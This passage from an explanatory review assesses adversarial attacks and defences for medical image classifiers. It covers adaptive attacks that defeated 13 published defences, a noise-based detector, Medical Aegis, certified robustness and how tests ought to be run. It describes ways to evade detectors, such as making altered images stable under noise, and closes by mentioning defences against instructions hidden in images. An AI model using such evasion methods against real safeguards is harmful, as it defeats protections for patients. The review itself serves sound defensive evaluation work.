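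Not every defence failed completely. One group had trained a separate detector for each class and tested the system carefully, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attack. The attack reduced the accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and of another from 55% to 37%. Ordinary adversarial training achieves more than 37%, so the separate detectors offered no advantage over it.

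These results also cast doubt on Levy and colleagues' argument that medical defences fail because they let attackers use the model's gradients. One of the 13 defences deliberately made its gradients useless, and its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the gradients by averaging over many slightly different copies of each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Hiding the gradients made the attack slower to compute and undid the benefit of adversarial training.

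### How researchers have tested medical defences

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* lists 70 defence papers from 2018 to 2024, with the attacks used in each. The table sorts the papers by those attacks. A paper counts as basic only if every attack listed for it is FGSM, BIM (also called I-FGSM), PGD or Carlini-Wagner.

| Attacks listed | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only FGSM, BIM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner | 35 |
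| At least one of AutoAttack, AutoPGD, SPSA, Square Attack or HopSkipJump | 11 |
| Other attacks, such as DeepFool or universal perturbations | 23 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Half of the papers relied only on four well-known methods, and seven of those papers used only single-step FGSM. The 11 papers in the second row used tougher standard tests. AutoAttack and AutoPGD adjust their own settings as they run. The other three methods work without gradients, so they can expose a defence that merely hides its gradients.

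This count can't show how many defences faced an adaptive attack, because the survey lists each attack but not whether anyone adapted it to the defence. One entry appears to be *Medical Aegis*, but it omits the adaptive attacks that its designers ran. PGD can also be a reasonable test of adversarial training, which more than half of the 35 papers used, because that defence is part of the model's parameters and any attack on the model also attacks the defence. PGD is much weaker evidence that a separate detector works if the attack ignores the detector. The survey covers skin, eye and microscope images as well as radiology.

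The choice of attack can greatly change the result. The survey's own benchmark includes an undefended classifier of retinal photographs that was 71.3% accurate on unaltered images. With changes of up to 2/255, its accuracy was 38.8% under FGSM, 8.8% under PGD and 3.8% under AutoAttack, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack about tenfold.

The same benchmark shows why accuracy under attack means little without accuracy on unaltered images. One adversarially trained model kept 49.2% accuracy under PGD with changes of 8/255, while the undefended model fell to 0%. But the trained model was only 55.0% accurate on unaltered images, in a task with two possible answers, so it had learned very little that an attack could disrupt.

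*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, by Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, reviews 16 peer-reviewed papers, most of them about attacks rather than defences. Every paper used a single dataset, and nine used a single network architecture. Only two tested a defence that Ghamizi and colleagues considered strong, and five others tested weak or already broken ones. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks such as PGD, but with very few steps and small budgets.

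Nine of the 16 papers also reduced the task to two classes, such as healthy and diseased. Ghamizi and colleagues argue that this makes models look more robust than they are, because a real chest X-ray can show several diseases at once and a model that must separate many labels is easier to confuse. Results from the study of easily detected attacks support this argument. FGSM with changes of 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 16.3% for the study's two-class X-ray model, 10.1% for the three-class model and 3.0% for the four-class model. The models with more classes were somewhat less accurate before the attack, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

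### A noise-based detector from October 2025

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2025) describes a detector that needs no training. It adds faint random noise to a scan and measures how much the model's answer changes. The noise should hardly affect the answer for a clean scan, but it disrupts the precise pattern that an adversarial perturbation depends on, so the answer for an altered scan should move back toward the correct one.

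The detector repeats this eight times and takes the median change. It raises an alarm if the change exceeds a threshold,

θ = 2 · std(t),

where t is the set of changes that noise causes in clean images and std is their standard deviation. If those changes follow a normal distribution, about 95% of clean images fall within the threshold.

The researchers used three public datasets: children's chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs. They reduced each to two classes, merging three types of brain tumour into one class and 46 eye conditions into another. They attacked three networks with FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips the network's answer. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of the attacked images and raised false alarms on 3.0% of the clean ones. The abstract reports accuracy of up to 99.8%, but that figure seems to be the detection rate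 in the best of 36 combinations of attack, network and dataset.

The 94.8% excludes attacks that failed to change the model's answer. This is defensible because a failed attack does no direct harm, but it also removes hard-to-detect cases. For one network on chest X-rays, detection was 86.1% when the researchers included failed attacks, even with a threshold chosen by hand. They also tried five noise strengths and based the main results on the one that worked best overall, apparently using the same test images.

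Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska criticize a rival detector for being vulnerable to adaptive attacks, but they did not test their own detector against one. They nevertheless conclude that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against it, because an attack that survives noise is difficult to create.

One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated used the same idea. It added noise to photographs and checked whether the model's scores shifted, and its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. It caught 17% when Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered images whose scores resembled those of a genuine image from another class. When they also made the altered images stable under noise, it caught none, and every attack still fooled the classifier.

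That experiment used small color photographs and allowed changes of 8/255, about three times the largest change in the radiology study, so the new detector might be harder to beat. Still, the earlier result contradicts the claim that noise makes an adaptive attack impossible.

Even the standard attacks in the October study were unusually easy to detect, because each iterative attack stopped as soon as the model's answer flipped. Noise can easily push an image back across the decision boundary if it has only just crossed it. Suppose an attack stops at a disease score of 0.1, a probability of 52%, and noise lowers the score to −1.5. The probability falls by 34 percentage points to 18%. If the attack instead continues to a score of 6 and noise lowers it to 3, the probability falls only from 99.8% to 95.3%. A detector that flags changes above 10 points would catch the first attack but miss the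 second.

Attacks of the second kind are not unusual. In Finlayson and colleagues' white-box attack, the images were classified with an average confidence of 100%. Running the same attacks for longer would have helped show how much noise it takes to weaken such an attack on these models.

### Ten attacks in 100,000 scans

A false alarm rate of 3.0% sounds low, but attacks on scans are presumably very rare. Suppose a hospital network runs the detector on 100,000 scans, and 10 of them have been attacked. At a detection rate of 94.8%, it catches

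10 × 0.948 ≈ 9

of the attacks. It also raises about

99,990 × 0.030 ≈ 3,000

false alarms. Only about one alarm in 317 is genuine. Staff who investigated the first 300 would most likely find at most one or two attacks, and would have every reason to stop looking.

The figure of 10 attacks is invented, since nobody has documented an attack outside research. With fewer attacks, an even smaller share of the alarms would be genuine. Catching all 10 would hardly help, because there would still be 3,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one clean scan in 10,500. Levy and colleagues set MGM to flag 5% of clean images, which would produce about 5,000 false alarms in the same example.

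A detector like this is probably unnecessary if software can check the flagged scans without involving a radiologist, by comparing each one with the scanner's own copy or checking its digital signature if it has one. Such checks could make the detector's alarms useful, but a hospital that can run them automatically on 3,000 scans can probably run them on all 100,000.

The detector's false alarms tend to pick out borderline cases. In the hand-tuned chest X-ray test, it flagged 1.8% of the clean images that the model classified correctly and confidently, while the rate for the other clean images works out at about 5.4%. Joel and colleagues thought borderline cases worth sending to a radiologist even without an attacker. A hospital might reasonably use the detector for that purpose, as long as nobody treats an alarm as evidence of tampering.

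### Medical Aegis

Some designers have tested their own defences much more rigorously. Yao and colleagues tested their defence, *Medical Aegis*, against an attacker who knew everything about it, including its parameters, and report that it withstood the attacks.

In a network that reads retinal photographs, an attack designed to raise the average activation increased it by 481% near the output but by only 7% in an early layer. An attacker can therefore imitate a clean image's late activations quite easily, but probably leaves traces in the early ones. Most earlier detectors used only late layers.

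*Medical Aegis* has two parts. The "Cushion" compresses the image as a JPEG, which removes fine detail that an attacker could exploit. With strong compression, the 481% increase dropped to 54%. The "Shield" is a set of detectors, one for each diagnosis, that use both early and late activations. Yao and colleagues trained the Shield on attacks designed to fool it, to prepare it for attackers who know about it.

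The table shows the AUROC for detecting two kinds of adaptive attack on chest X-rays. One kind makes the altered image's activations resemble those of clean images. The other changes the diagnosis while directly lowering the score the detector uses to flag attacks. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 16/256, about 6% of the intensity range.

| Network and defence | Imitating clean activations | Attacking the detector directly |
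|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Shield only | 0.97–0.98 | 0.90–0.93 |
| ResNet-50, full *Medical Aegis* | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16, Shield only | 0.99 | 0.91–0.92 |
| VGG-16, full *Medical Aegis* | 1.00 | 0.997 |

These results are much better than those of the five defences that Levy and colleagues tested, which did not include *Medical Aegis*. *Medical Aegis* shows that some designers of medical defences do consider attackers who know the defence.

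One result suggests that the adaptive attacks could have been stronger. On retinal photographs, a standard Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the AUROC of the full system to 0.923 with ResNet-50, whereas no adaptive attack reduced it below 0.987. An attacker who knows everything about the defence can choose the standard attack, so the best adaptive attack should do at least as well. The two kinds of attack used different measures of the size of a change, which may explain some of the gap. Yao and colleagues suspect that the Shield had become too specialized in adaptive attacks.

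The attack on the detector also had two goals, changing the diagnosis and avoiding detection, which were added together with no reported adjustment of their relative weight. Tramèr and colleagues found that such combinations often need careful tuning. If the balance is wrong, the attack can succeed at one goal but fail at the other, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

Yao and colleagues ran all the tests themselves, on two datasets with two classes each. The chest X-rays came from the same public collection of children's X-rays that the October study used. They report detection rates at a setting that rejects 10% of clean images, which would mean about 10,000 false alarms in the example of 100,000 scans. An AUROC close to 1 suggests that a setting with far fewer false alarms might work, but they did not report results for one.

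### Proof instead of testing

An experiment can show that a particular attack failed, but a better attack might still succeed. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that, without a certificate, even the defence they found most convincing can only be evaluated empirically. Certified robustness provides a mathematical proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the model's answer for a given image. The proof also holds against adaptive attackers, because it covers every perturbation up to that size.

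The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing. The model classifies many copies of a scan, each with different random noise, and gives the most common answer. Changing the scan slightly can shift the vote by only a limited amount. For a choice between two diagnoses, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer can't change as long as the perturbation's total size is less than

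R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Because p is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%.

The guaranteed budget can be very small. Suppose σ is 0.25, a quarter of the full intensity range, and 99% of noisy copies get the same answer. Then

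R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

A change of δ to every pixel of a 224 × 224 image has a total size of 224δ. The proof therefore covers changes of up to 0.58/224 ≈ 0.0026 to every pixel, about two-thirds of a grey level out of 255. That would cover the attack with ε = 0.002 in Joel and colleagues' experiments but not the one with ε = 0.004. Noise this heavy would hide many faint findings, so the model would probably be less accurate on ordinary scans. With noise of 0.03, the level in the October detector's main results, the proof would cover only changes of less than a tenth of a grey level.

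A larger guarantee is not always better in medicine. Imagine a faint nodule 10 pixels across, in a square patch that is brighter than the surrounding lung by 0.05 of the intensity range. Erasing it changes 100 pixels by 0.05 each, a total size of

√(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5.

This is below 0.58, so a model with that guarantee must give the same answer whether the nodule is there or not. If the nodule is the only sign of disease, that answer is wrong for one of the two images, so proving that an answer is stable does not prove that it is correct.

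A certificate also doesn't cover changes outside its budget. A tumour added by CT-GAN far exceeds all of these limits, and a false pixel spacing or a poisoned training set isn't a pixel perturbation.

### What an adequate test would include

Researchers should test a detector together with the classifier it protects. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong answer and the detector does not flag the image. Separate scores for the two can mislead, because the images that best fool one may not fool the other. Researchers should also report the false alarm rate at which they measured attack success.

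The attack has to include every step the scan passes through, such as resizing, compression and added noise. Testers should give it more iterations and more random starting points until its success rate stops rising. They should also run it with almost no limit on how much it can change the image. It should then be able to force any answer, so if it still fails, it is probably faulty. Tramèr and colleagues noticed this warning sign in one of the defences they later defeated.

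The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of attack. A complicated defence should do better than adversarial training alone, for a similar loss of accuracy on unaltered scans. The test should use scans from several hospitals and a model that recognizes several diseases, and it should count missed disease separately from false findings. Ghamizi and colleagues point out that confusing two diseases that share a treatment does less harm than confusing two that need different ones.

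Measuring a low false alarm rate takes many clean scans. If a detector raises no false alarms on n scans, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The chest X-ray test set in the October study had 624 images. Even with no false alarms on any of them, the true rate could be 0.48%, or 480 false alarms in 100,000 scans. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 clean scans with no false alarms.

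Finally, people other than the designers should attack the finished defence, with access to its code and parameters. Designers have little incentive to keep looking for weaknesses once their own attack has failed. Tramèr and colleagues defeated defences from 13 groups, nearly all of which had already tried an adaptive attack. All 13 had published their code or supplied it on request, which made the retests possible. The same rule should apply to defences against other attacks, including those tried on diffusion-altered X-rays and the prompts meant to stop models from following instructions hidden in images.
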